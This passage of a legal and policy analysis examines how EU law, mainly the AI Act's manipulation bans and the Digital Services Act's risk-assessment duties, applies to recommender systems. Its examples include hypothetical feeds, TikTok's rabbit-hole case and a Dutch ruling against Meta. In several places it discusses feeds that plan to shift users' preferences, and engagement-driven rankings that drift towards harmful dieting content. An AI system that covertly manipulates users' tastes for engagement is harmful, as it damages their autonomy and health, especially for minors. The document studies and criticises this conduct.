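The Commission interprets an informed decision as requiring knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. Impairing people's ability to make such a decision can include interfering with how they form opinions and beliefs. Preference change can therefore be relevant to a case as a step towards a decision.

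The relevant harms are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and wider harm to society can count in addition to these. The European Commission would judge whether harm is significant by its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and by how vulnerable the affected people are. Lasting harm would usually qualify as significant, but a bruise normally would not.

The Commission also explicitly accepts harm that builds up over time, including psychological harm that may not be obvious at first, and counts cumulative effects towards severity. A regulator need not wait for harm from addiction-like behaviour to appear if that harm is reasonably likely. This helps with the problem, raised by Carroll and colleagues, that each recommendation may be harmless on its own. The regulator can treat the whole series as the cause, though it must still show that the series was likely to cause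 the harm.

The European Commission judges causation partly by whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. For example, a provider is not responsible for a user's depression if it was caused by events in the user's private life that the provider could not have known about.

### Exploiting vulnerabilities under Article 5(1)(b)

The second ban requires less proof than the first. The regulator must show that a system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or particular social or economic position. The exploitation must aim to materially distort behaviour or have that effect, and the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The regulator does not have to show that the system used a particular technique. It also does not have to prove an impaired ability to decide, because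 the law treats people in these groups as already less able to protect themselves.

The clearest examples involve children. The European Commission describes a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. It also describes systems that keep young users dependent on a service, and lists anxiety, depression, body dissatisfaction and eating disorders among the possible results. Risks that may be acceptable for adults will often be unacceptable for children, and the Commission favours precaution where the evidence is uncertain.

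The economic category covers poverty, and may also cover temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. An algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes would exploit this kind of vulnerability. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone may experience it. A companion app that exploits lonely adults would have to be challenged under Article 5(1)(a), which has more requirements.

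Accidental effects on a vulnerable group do not automatically amount to exploitation. But a company can still breach Article 5 if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in a specific social or economic situation, knows that this is likely to harm them significantly, and does nothing. A case could therefore depend on the company's internal research, which gives companies a reason to avoid doing such research.

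### Advertising, recommendations and lawful persuasion

Neither ban is meant to stop ordinary persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as open influence that gives people accurate information and lets them weigh it. It describes manipulation as mostly covert and often benefiting the manipulator at the person's expense.

Personalised advertising is lawful under Article 5 unless it uses one of the banned techniques or exploits a vulnerability in a harmful way. The Commission regards a system as manipulative if it secretly detects consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. Such a system would break Article 5 only if it were likely to cause significant harm.

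The European Commission also regards a recommender as engaged in persuasion if its personalised recommendations are based on "transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls". This assumes that the user's preferences exist before the system acts. If the recommender helped to create those preferences, a match between them and its suggestions is weak evidence that it respected the user's choice.

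Consent can make an otherwise suspect technique acceptable. For example, the Commission says that an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if it works openly and users freely agree to it. This resembles the meta-preference test, because the user has chosen both the change and the method. Compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, also counts in a company's favour.

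### Two feeds under the test

Suppose a 35-year-old woman opens a video app to look for recipes. The feed maximises watch time, and she lingers on videos about losing weight. Over eight months the recommendations move from recipes to fasting, and then to videos praising diets of a few hundred calories a day. She stops eating normally and ends up in hospital.

In a second hypothetical case, a music service has bought an exclusive jazz catalogue, as in the example from Hou and colleagues. It trains its recommender to lead listeners towards jazz in small steps. After a year, a man who used to listen to folk music listens mostly to jazz.

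The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to both adults, and Article 5(1)(b) to the dieting feed if the user were 15.

| Element | Adult, dieting feed | Fifteen-year-old, dieting feed | Adult, music feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique, or exploitation of a vulnerability | Uncertain | Probably met if the feed exploits immaturity | Arguable, because the target is hidden |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Probably met | Probably met | Arguable |
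| Impaired ability to decide | Uncertain | Not required | Doubtful |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Met if the feed caused the dieting | Not listed separately | Probably met |
| Significant harm | Met | Met | Fails |

The woman's injury is easily serious enough to meet Article 5's harm requirement, but the regulator may struggle to identify a banned technique. The company will argue that the app showed her more of what she was already watching, that she could have skipped any video, and that the company publishes its main ranking factors. To rebut this, the regulator needs evidence that the system did more than respond to her existing interests.

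The company's logs might provide it. Perhaps they show that the system kept recommending fasting videos that she usually skipped, losing watch time at first because people who come to like such videos watch far more later. The planning system in the ten-round example follows the same strategy, and the company could hardly call it incidental. If the system only predicted her next click, her illness would be just as serious, but the case would be much weaker.

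It is also debatable whether she could make an informed decision. She knew what fasting was and could have read about the risks. But she didn't know that the feed was becoming more extreme or that it was affecting her interest in such videos, and the European Commission treats knowledge of a system's effects as part of an informed decision. Some of the videos may have contained false medical claims, but it is unclear whether a recommender "presents" false information when it ranks somebody else's video.

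For a 15-year-old, both of these difficulties largely disappear. The regulator would still have to show exploitation, because the Commission distinguishes deliberately addictive features from ordinary efforts to engage users that respect children's safety. Article 5(1)(b) might also cover an adult with a long-standing eating disorder, if the disorder counts as a disability.

The music service fails to qualify for a different reason: a taste for jazz isn't a significant harm. The European Commission concludes that a similar service, which detects listeners' moods and picks songs to match while limiting depressing ones, is not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The man's service was trained to change what he likes, which makes this the more deliberate preference shift of the two. The service would still fail to qualify if he had said beforehand that he never wanted to become a jazz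 listener.

### Proving intent, causation and harm

A regulator need not prove that anyone at the company meant to manipulate users, but it may have to show that the system's behaviour was more than incidental. Franklin and colleagues (2023) cite a test for this that does not depend on whether software has a mind. Under the test, a system aims at an outcome through an action if it could have acted differently, can recognise when the outcome occurs, predicts that the action will lead to it, and benefits from the outcome.

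The planning system in the ten-round example passes the test. It could have shown item A, it records the user's rising interest in B, it predicts that showing B will raise that interest, and it gains clicks from doing so. The next-click system fails on prediction, because it has no model of how a recommendation changes the user's later tastes. So the regulator needs to know how far ahead a system plans and how the company trained it. The written objective alone isn't enough, because Krueger and colleagues found that the training method matters too.

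Even good data may not show whether a feed harmed a particular person. In a hypothetical experiment, 2 in every 1,000 people with the normal feed develop an eating disorder, compared with 1 in 1,000 with a different feed. Among a million users, the normal feed would therefore cause about 1,000 additional cases, but nobody could tell which 1,000 of the 2,000 people with the disorder would have developed it anyway. A regulator could use this result because the ban covers harm that is reasonably likely, but a patient who sued for damages under ordinary liability law might be unable to prove that the feed caused their illness.

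In the same example, the average user is unaffected, so a company could argue that a feed which leaves 998 people in 1,000 healthy does not substantially distort an average person's behaviour. The European Commission allows authorities to examine specific individuals or vulnerable groups where the average is a poor guide. But the regulator then has to find those people in the company's data and show that the feed affected them more than others.

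The shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X would probably not qualify. A court might well consider the effect minor, and a more conservative opinion about current events is not among the harms the Commission lists. Broader damage to democracy could add to another harm, but the Commission does not clearly treat it as enough on its own.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that violates either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion.

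The bans require companies to keep prohibited systems off the market and out of use, but not to file reports or obtain approval. For lawful businesses, the main burden is working out where the limits are. The European Commission encourages companies that use techniques near the limit to explain how their systems work, give users control and follow industry standards. It also expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards before release. A company that has documented such steps will find it easier to argue that any manipulation was incidental or any harm unforeseeable.

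At first, national market surveillance authorities, which operate within the EU's product safety system, enforced the ban. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. An amending law changed this for the largest services in July 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the European Commission now has exclusive power over AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission also supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both. Its AI Office therefore handles AI features on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, while a national authority still handles a small firm's companion app that runs on another company's model.

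The Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Rijo reports that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, and that the total could not exceed ten years. A long period is useful when harm takes years to emerge, but less so if the company has replaced the model and deleted the logs by then.

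The amending law also added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers tools that "nudify" people and the other covers the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its final vote. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, confirms that they rolled back nothing already in force, so the manipulation bans remain and still concern behaviour.

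### What the critics asked for

The enacted ban is broader than the European Commission's 2021 draft, which prohibited only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. Franklin and colleagues noted in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the draft covered only physical or psychological harm.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, used cognitive psychology to criticise the draft. They wanted its account of manipulation to draw on behavioural science and research into preference change. They also proposed a wider concept of vulnerability, based on psychological differences that a system can exploit, and a wider concept of harm that included lost time and violations of the right to an unmanipulated opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022) called for the Act to drop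 the word "subliminal" and count harm to society.

A related article on the OECD's AI policy site, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, makes five recommendations based on this criticism. The final text of the Act fully meets one, probably the most important, by covering manipulative and deceptive techniques that are not subliminal. The article cites a meta-analysis in which subliminal stimuli had a small and statistically insignificant effect, so the original draft would have banned techniques that hardly work.

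The critics nearly got the change they wanted on vulnerability. The version that Parliament adopted in June 2023 covered the exploitation of people's "known or predicted personality traits", but the enacted Article 5(1)(b) omits those words. The European Commission says that exploiting weaknesses that 5(1)(b) doesn't cover can still fall under Article 5(1)(a), but a regulator would then also have to prove a banned technique and an impaired decision.

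The Act reflects the other recommendations less fully. Lost time alone does not count as harm, though insomnia caused by a feed that keeps people awake might. Under Article 5(1)(a), the regulator must prove both damage to autonomy and some further harm. The Act requires informed consent for one special category of real-world tests, but Article 5 has no general rule about experiments that platforms run on their users. Article 5 also doesn't require "sludge audits" to find features that steer people for the operator's benefit.

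The issue of preferences came up again in 2023, before the law was final, when Franklin and colleagues proposed that the Act expressly prohibit systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. They argued that a system could change someone's preferences with no visible effect on behaviour at the time, and so cause harmful behaviour much later. Legislators kept the reference to behaviour and did not add preferences.

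The ban covers harm that has not yet happened but is reasonably likely, so a regulator could in principle act after a person's preferences change and before the harmful behaviour occurs, if it could predict the behaviour from the change. The law does not cover preference change that never leads to significant harm, however strongly the person would have objected to it.

### The case for keeping the ban narrow

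Including such changes would create serious difficulties, because music teachers, charities and holiday companies all try to change what people want, and increasingly use AI to do it. A ban on distorting preferences would need some way to separate their work from manipulation. The four tests described earlier can give different results for the same series of running videos, so a company could not reliably tell in advance whether it was breaking the ban. Since companies could be fined up to 7 per cent of turnover, many would avoid anything doubtful, including services that people value.

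The harm requirement keeps some beneficial services outside the ban. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some temporary stress and discomfort, but the health benefit outweighs it, so the ban does not cover the chatbot. Under a rule against covertly changing preferences, the chatbot would need a special exemption.

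A narrow ban also makes sense if other laws deal with lesser wrongs. EU consumer law already prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm. The Digital Services Act bans deceptive interfaces on online platforms, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would also address manipulative design.

These are good arguments for requiring harm, but they are less convincing as a defence of the rest of the wording, because a narrow rule gives companies legal certainty only if they can tell where it ends. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* criticises the Act for imprecise definitions and for gaps that make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Engineers cannot learn from the guidelines when a feed stops following a user's tastes and starts purposefully creating them. That uncertainty matters less for a music service, which is unlikely to cause significant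 harm. A video platform with millions of users, some at risk of an eating disorder, cannot rely on the same defence, so its safest course is to look for such risks and record what it does about them.

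## Duties to assess and reduce risk under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services that has applied in full since February 2024, requires very large online platforms and search engines to look for such risks and record their response. The law counts a service as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. To enforce these duties, the European Commission has to prove that a company assessed a risk carelessly or did too little to reduce it, which the company's own documents can often establish. A regulator enforcing the AI Act's manipulation ban instead has to prove facts about users, such as an impaired decision.

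### The yearly cycle

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) obliges each company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service, including its algorithms. The company must do this at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must also consider how the design of its recommender system affects these risks.

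Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists options from the article, including changes to the service's design, default settings and recommender.

Under Article 37, an independent auditor, paid by the platform, checks the platform's compliance each year. The auditor's opinion may be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or has comments, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. Article 42 requires the platform to publish its risk assessment, its measures to reduce risk and the audit within three months of receiving the audit, although it may remove confidential information. Article 40 entitles the Commission to data and to an explanation of how a recommender works and how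 the platform tested it. The article also gives approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings, to which the company may reply. It can then adopt a decision or accept commitments from the company and make them binding. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, 6 per cent of which would be about $11 billion. Actual fines have been much lower. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included poor access to public data for researchers.

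### Which risks could include preference change

Article 34 groups systemic risks into four categories. None mentions preferences, but three of them could cover some kinds of preference change.

| Category in Article 34 | Preference change that could fall within it |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | Hardly any, because a new taste for lawful videos does not make them illegal |
| Fundamental rights | Changes that interfere with the freedom to hold opinions, with privacy or with the rights of the child |
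| Civic discourse, elections and public security | Shifts in political opinion among many users |
| Public health, minors, gender-based violence, and physical and mental well-being | Compulsive use, or a growing appetite for content that worsens an eating disorder |

The Commission has relied mainly on the last category in its cases about feeds. Recital 83, an explanatory passage in the Act, recognises that interface design may stimulate behavioural addictions (Isola, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*). But the Act doesn't define well-being. Baranowska and Malgieri (2026), in *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being*, propose a way to measure it. They would first assess how a service captures attention, using time spent, losing track of time, late-night use and the intensity of what people see. Then they would ask whether this damages autonomy, health or social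 participation.

Because their proposal includes autonomy, it comes close to the meta-preference test. A person who keeps scrolling after deciding to stop has lost some control, and a regulator could act on that without a diagnosis of addiction. The proposal works less well for someone like Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she no longer minded eating badly, because she would report no loss of control.

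The political category is also promising in theory. A shift like the one Gauthier and colleagues measured on X would probably not count as significant harm under the AI Act, but a platform could reasonably have to assess it as a risk to civic discourse. In the main election case so far, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled the 2024 presidential election. According to the digital rights group EFF, the proceedings focus on outsiders manipulating the recommender and on political advertising. They do not address whether the recommender changes opinions when nobody is abusing it.

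The dieting feed from the previous section would be a much easier case under the Digital Services Act than under the AI Act. The company would have to assess the drift towards extreme diets even if no user had yet fallen ill and the system had not planned ahead. The jazz service would again fall outside the rules, because coming to like jazz is not a negative effect on anything in the table.

### February 2026: addictive design

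The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in early 2024 and published its preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission argues that these constantly "reward" users with new content and shift them into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control.

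The Commission thinks TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's safeguards too weak, because the screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and the parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission based these views on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to official questions, along with published research and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction.

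The European Commission suggested that TikTok change the basic design of its service. It could disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. An EU official told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that investigators had found serious shortcomings in several of TikTok's risk assessments, and that adding friction was "not fundamentally impossible". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

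### November 2026: rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings about the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes a rabbit hole as a process that draws users into an increasingly narrow, and sometimes more extreme, stream of content. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, this happens because the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. These recommendations can harm people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image.

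Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data and examined some 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists. They deliberately left out illegal videos and videos that broke TikTok's own rules. Officials said that one video from a trend such as "what I eat in a day" or "SkinnyTok" may look harmless, but hundreds or thousands in a row can damage a person's mental health.

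TikTok already offered ways out of these sequences, but the Commission considers them ineffective. In its view, "dispersion", TikTok's method of mixing other subjects into the feed, does not reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the button is weak because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something.

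The Commission therefore wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal. It also asks for controls that are easier to find and for regular tests of the algorithm. TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented its platform's architecture, and that it already gives users "direct and intuitive control".

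By early December 2026, neither set of findings had led to a final decision or to commitments on the design of the feed. TikTok's binding commitments of December 2025 covered only advertising transparency. The case has been open long enough that a child who was 13 when it began is now 15 or 16. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, notes that these proceedings have no fixed deadlines and that the Commission says it wants to solve the problem, not to punish the company.

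### Why the November findings matter

Officials told journalists that the November action was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform. As far as they knew, it was also the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. The February findings mentioned the recommender alongside features such as autoplay, which a company can remove without changing how it chooses videos. But in November the Commission objected to how the platform chooses videos and to one of the main signals it uses to do so. Officials also called the case a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, a bill the Commission proposed in September 2026 that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

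Viewing time, like the clicks in Kasirzadeh and Evans's example of the two students, does not show a person's motive. A teenager with an eating disorder may watch dieting videos to the end without wanting to see more of them, and the Commission complains that TikTok's system treats such viewing as a sign of interest.

Asking users what they want would reduce such mistakes, but it is less useful once a feed has changed what they want, since someone who has come to enjoy fasting videos may sincerely ask for more. It could also cost TikTok money, because what users say they want is a poorer guide to what keeps them watching.

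The Commission objects to the sequence of videos, which is the same whether the feed created an interest in dieting or responded to an existing one. It therefore doesn't have to determine which happened, which is the hardest measurement problem in research on preference change. But this approach limits what the case can achieve, because a final decision on these grounds would protect people from harmful sequences and not from unwanted changes in taste as such.

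Outsiders can't yet judge the strength of the evidence. Officials kept their testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, although TikTok can examine the Commission's file. The published experiments on video feeds don't help much, because they measured political attitudes rather than eating disorders or depression. The legal breach concerns how well TikTok assessed and reduced foreseeable risks, so the Commission may not need to prove that the feed made any particular person ill. But if TikTok challenges a demand to drop viewing time, judges will probably want to know how much harm that would prevent.

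TikTok may have better evidence than the Commission. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, into the death of a 16-year-old boy by suicide in 2022. Before his death he had watched a long run of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Researchers need large control groups to measure the long-term effects of a feed, but a company with good reason to think a safeguard protects people can't easily justify withholding it from millions of them, whatever it might learn.

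### What platforms report about their recommenders

TikTok had described the rabbit-hole problem in its own risk report for 2025, calling it "Concentrated Content". According to Isola, TikTok acknowledged in the report that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video follows the rules.

The report then puts this risk under "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the group only as a whole, with severity as medium-high, probability as likely and the risk that remains after its safeguards as medium. Readers therefore can't tell how serious TikTok considers rabbit holes on their own, or how its rating for minors would differ from its rating for adults. For adults, the report attributes risks to "the way some Adult Users use the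 Platform" and doesn't mention the ranking as a cause.

Isola also finds that TikTok supports the medium rating with evidence about a different safeguard, the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't show whether it works. TikTok also doesn't state in the report how much repetition it allows, and the limit could be generous. For example, a rule against showing two dieting videos in a row would still allow 50 in every 100.

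Chapman and Steinberg compared the European risk reports of TikTok and Meta with internal documents released in American lawsuits. They found that screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls, which users have to operate themselves, often reached fewer than 2 per cent of minors. Meta had correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5 per cent.

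A low adoption rate makes that last condition easy to meet. If 2 per cent of minors turn on a tool that halves their time on the app, and they were average users beforehand, total use by minors falls by only 1 per cent. The company can truthfully report that it offers an effective tool, even though 98 per cent of minors get no benefit from it.

Plaintiffs brought many of the documents to light and had no reason to choose ones that favored the companies. The documents still show that both companies collected detailed data on compulsive and late-night use, and that each had placed millions of American minors in categories such as "problematic use" or "objectively harmful usage". Chapman and Steinberg found little of this data in the European reports, which describe safeguards at length but include no measures of their effectiveness.

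Meta's reports contain less than TikTok's on this subject. Isola found that the 2025 reports on Facebook and Instagram do not treat addictive design as a distinct risk. Meta explains that effects on physical and mental health are relevant to every problem it assesses and therefore raise the severity scores throughout. That is a reasonable way to organise an assessment, but it means that Meta does not have to explain anywhere in the reports what an endless personalised feed does to people. The civil society groups Liberties and EPD noted that an earlier pair of reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the platforms have different users and content.

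TikTok may have responded more to pressure from the Commission than to its own risk analysis. In 2023 it identified ten systemic risks, none of them about excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the Commission opened its case, it added a category that included online well-being, with measures such as a default 60-minute daily screen-time setting for minors. Isola thinks the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. TikTok renamed the category in 2025 but left the measures largely unchanged.

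The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, publishes a yearly overview of recurring risks. The second, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), appeared in July. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first overview, argues that the Board should examine the companies' assessments critically and use research by academics and civil society. If the Board only summarises what platforms report, it will repeat their omissions.

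### Audits and data for researchers

Audits could correct some of these weaknesses, but there is little sign that they have. TikTok and other platforms published their first audits in late 2024 (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*), yet TikTok's later risk report still had the gaps that Isola describes. Szymielewicz, in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, concludes that neither auditors nor outside researchers can yet critically evaluate the design of recommenders, and says both forms of oversight are "in their infancy".

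Auditing is difficult partly because an auditor needs a standard. An auditor can confirm that TikTok uses dispersion and that it works as TikTok intended. But if TikTok sets its own limit on repetition and can change it at any time, the auditor has no fixed standard for judging the result. The auditor also depends on the platform for its fee.

Researchers can assess risks independently if they can get the data. Under Article 40, they can access public data, such as posts and view counts, and those with official approval can request internal data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok, Facebook and Instagram did not give researchers adequate access to public data.

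Internal data could fill some of the gaps left by the earlier experiments on adult volunteers. Researchers might, for example, track how teenagers' feeds on phones narrow over a year. However, Article 40 gives researchers access to data but does not let them assign users to different feeds. Without random assignment, they would again struggle to tell whether a feed had changed people's tastes or responded to them. The most useful data to request may be the results of experiments the platform has already run.

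### Should platforms grade their own risks?

Critics object that the company decides what counts as a risk, how to score it and which evidence to publish, even though it earns money from the features it is assessing. Companies also object. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that Articles 34 and 35 rely on "self-incrimination", because a platform must explain why it is dangerous and then wait for the Commission to decide whether it has done enough. The firm thinks legislation or guidance should have set out the relevant risks clearly.

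These complaints come from opposite sides but concern the same bad incentive, which the AI Act's ban also creates. A company has a reason to avoid a frank study of how its feed changes users, because the study could become the main evidence against it.

Defenders of self-assessment reply that regulators know too little to prescribe a design. Services differ, and engineers change them constantly. A plausible reform can also backfire, as when chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. A broad duty covers designs invented after the law passed. And if officials wrote detailed ranking rules, they would gain influence over which lawful posts people see, which might be worse than the original problem.

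The TikTok case supports part of this reply. Officials said they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools, so the necessary knowledge is scarce. But they also said that their tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". An outsider can count how often a feed returns to the same subject without knowing how it works inside. Predicting what would happen if TikTok stopped using viewing time is much harder. Users might escape from rabbit holes, or they might get more sensational videos that collect likes quickly. Only TikTok can compare feeds with and without viewing time at full scale.

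The Commission would do better to specify what platforms must measure and publish than how they must rank content. It could require figures on how much of a user's feed concerns a single sensitive theme after a month, and on how long the feed takes to change after the user taps "not interested". The platform would choose the design and have to show that the figures improve. Chapman and Steinberg recommend a similar move from lists of safeguards to measured results. To detect preference change, platforms could also report results from long-term control groups and ask users whether they welcome the interests they have acquired. These tests would cost money and might show that a profitable feature does harm, which is a good reason to make them mandatory.

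Better measurement would not bring more services under the law. Baranowska and Malgieri point out that the duty to assess systemic risks excludes smaller services, such as dating apps, that also encourage dependence. The Commission can extend the duty to new kinds of service as they grow, and Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

Any order to redesign a feed must also respect the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. X invoked this freedom when the Commission objected to its "blue check" verification marks. The Commission replied in its 2025 decision that changing the marks was proportionate and left the essence of X's business intact. TikTok has a stronger argument, because personalised recommendation is central to its product and a Commission spokesperson has said the company must change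 its business model in Europe. If the EU's courts accept that argument, the Commission may have to settle for better controls and regular testing, while viewing time continues to shape the feed.

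## Letting users choose how their feed is ranked

The Digital Services Act already gives users some control over ranking, and a court can enforce these rules without evidence about anyone's health or state of mind. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small firms, to disclose the main factors behind their recommendations. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer or predict things about a person. A more ambitious proposal, usually called middleware, would let users have an independent company rank their feed. All of these measures leave the engagement-based feed in place for anyone who doesn't choose something else.

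### Disclosing the main parameters

Article 27 of the final Digital Services Act text (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a platform's terms and conditions to name the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees and to explain their relative importance. *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide from the law firm Freshfields, notes that the platform need not list every factor. If the platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them at any time, through a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking takes place.

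Platforms have done more to explain how they rank feeds than to let users control the ranking. Reviglio and Fabbri looked at Meta and TikTok in late 2024 for *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. Meta had published detailed accounts of the signals behind each type of recommendation, and TikTok had published a more general overview. The controls were mostly keyword and hashtag filters. Reviglio and Fabbri think the platforms adopted a "minimalist" reading of Article 27, under which they must make any existing options easy to reach but need not create them. The wording partly supports this reading, since the duty applies "where several options are available".

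Users would learn little about preference shifts even from a full explanation. In the ten-round example, a platform could truthfully give expected clicks as the main criterion for both the planning system and the next-click system, although only the planning system increases the user's taste for item B. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the impact of the Act's transparency rules depends on oversight bodies, which can demand information that users cannot check.

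### How platforms built the non-profiled feed

Article 38 requires at least one option that isn't based on profiling for each of a platform's recommender systems. An app with a home feed, a video feed and ranked comments therefore needs several. The Act doesn't specify what should replace the profile-based ranking. Facebook and Instagram offer posts from the accounts a user follows, in chronological order. TikTok, whose users rely less on following people, offers videos that are popular locally and around the world.

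A list of followed accounts is personal data, but a platform can use it without inferring anything about the user. The list may still reflect the algorithm's influence, because in the experiment on X, an algorithmic feed changed whom people followed.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has interpreted these duties strictly. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards the one based on profiling. While the non-profiled option is active, the platform should also stop collecting and processing data to profile the user. Otherwise it could keep refining its profile of the user's tastes and use it if they switch back.

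### Bits of Freedom v Meta

A Dutch lawsuit shows how hard the option could be to find and keep. In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, and other European organisations complained about Meta to the Irish regulator. Meta refused the group's demands, and talks between them failed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Bits of Freedom then went to the Amsterdam District Court in summary proceedings, a fast procedure that leads to a provisional ruling, seeking a decision before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025.

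The court ruled on 2 October after examining the apps screen by screen. The table is based on *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, a case summary by CADE, a civil society project.

| Screen | Non-profiled option | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home and comments, iOS and web | Direct switch on the screen | Yes |
| Instagram home on Android, and Reels on all versions | Hidden behind the logo or a label, or visible only after swiping | No |
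| Facebook home | Reached through a menu and a submenu | No |
| Facebook comments | Direct switch from "Most relevant" to "Latest" | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | None; Meta pointed to a search page | No |

Users who found the option could not keep it, because both apps returned them to the profiled feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app. The judge reasoned that choosing a non-profiled feed takes a deliberate act, so moving around the app can't count as a decision to reverse it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the finding that repeated choosing "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". The judge therefore found breaches of Articles 27 and 38, and of Article 25, which prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. The judge also linked the user's choice of feed to the freedom to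 gather information, which is essential to an election.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices persist and to make the option easy to access on the screens where it wasn't. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The judge rejected some of the group's other requests, including one for labels marking a feed as "Profiled".

Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and that it needed six to twelve months to carry one out. As Fabbri points out, together these arguments meant the order would never take effect. Meta then asked for a suspension until 31 January 2026, according to a ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025). On 28 October, the day before the vote, the court suspended enforcement until 31 December, so the order came too late for the election that had made the case urgent.

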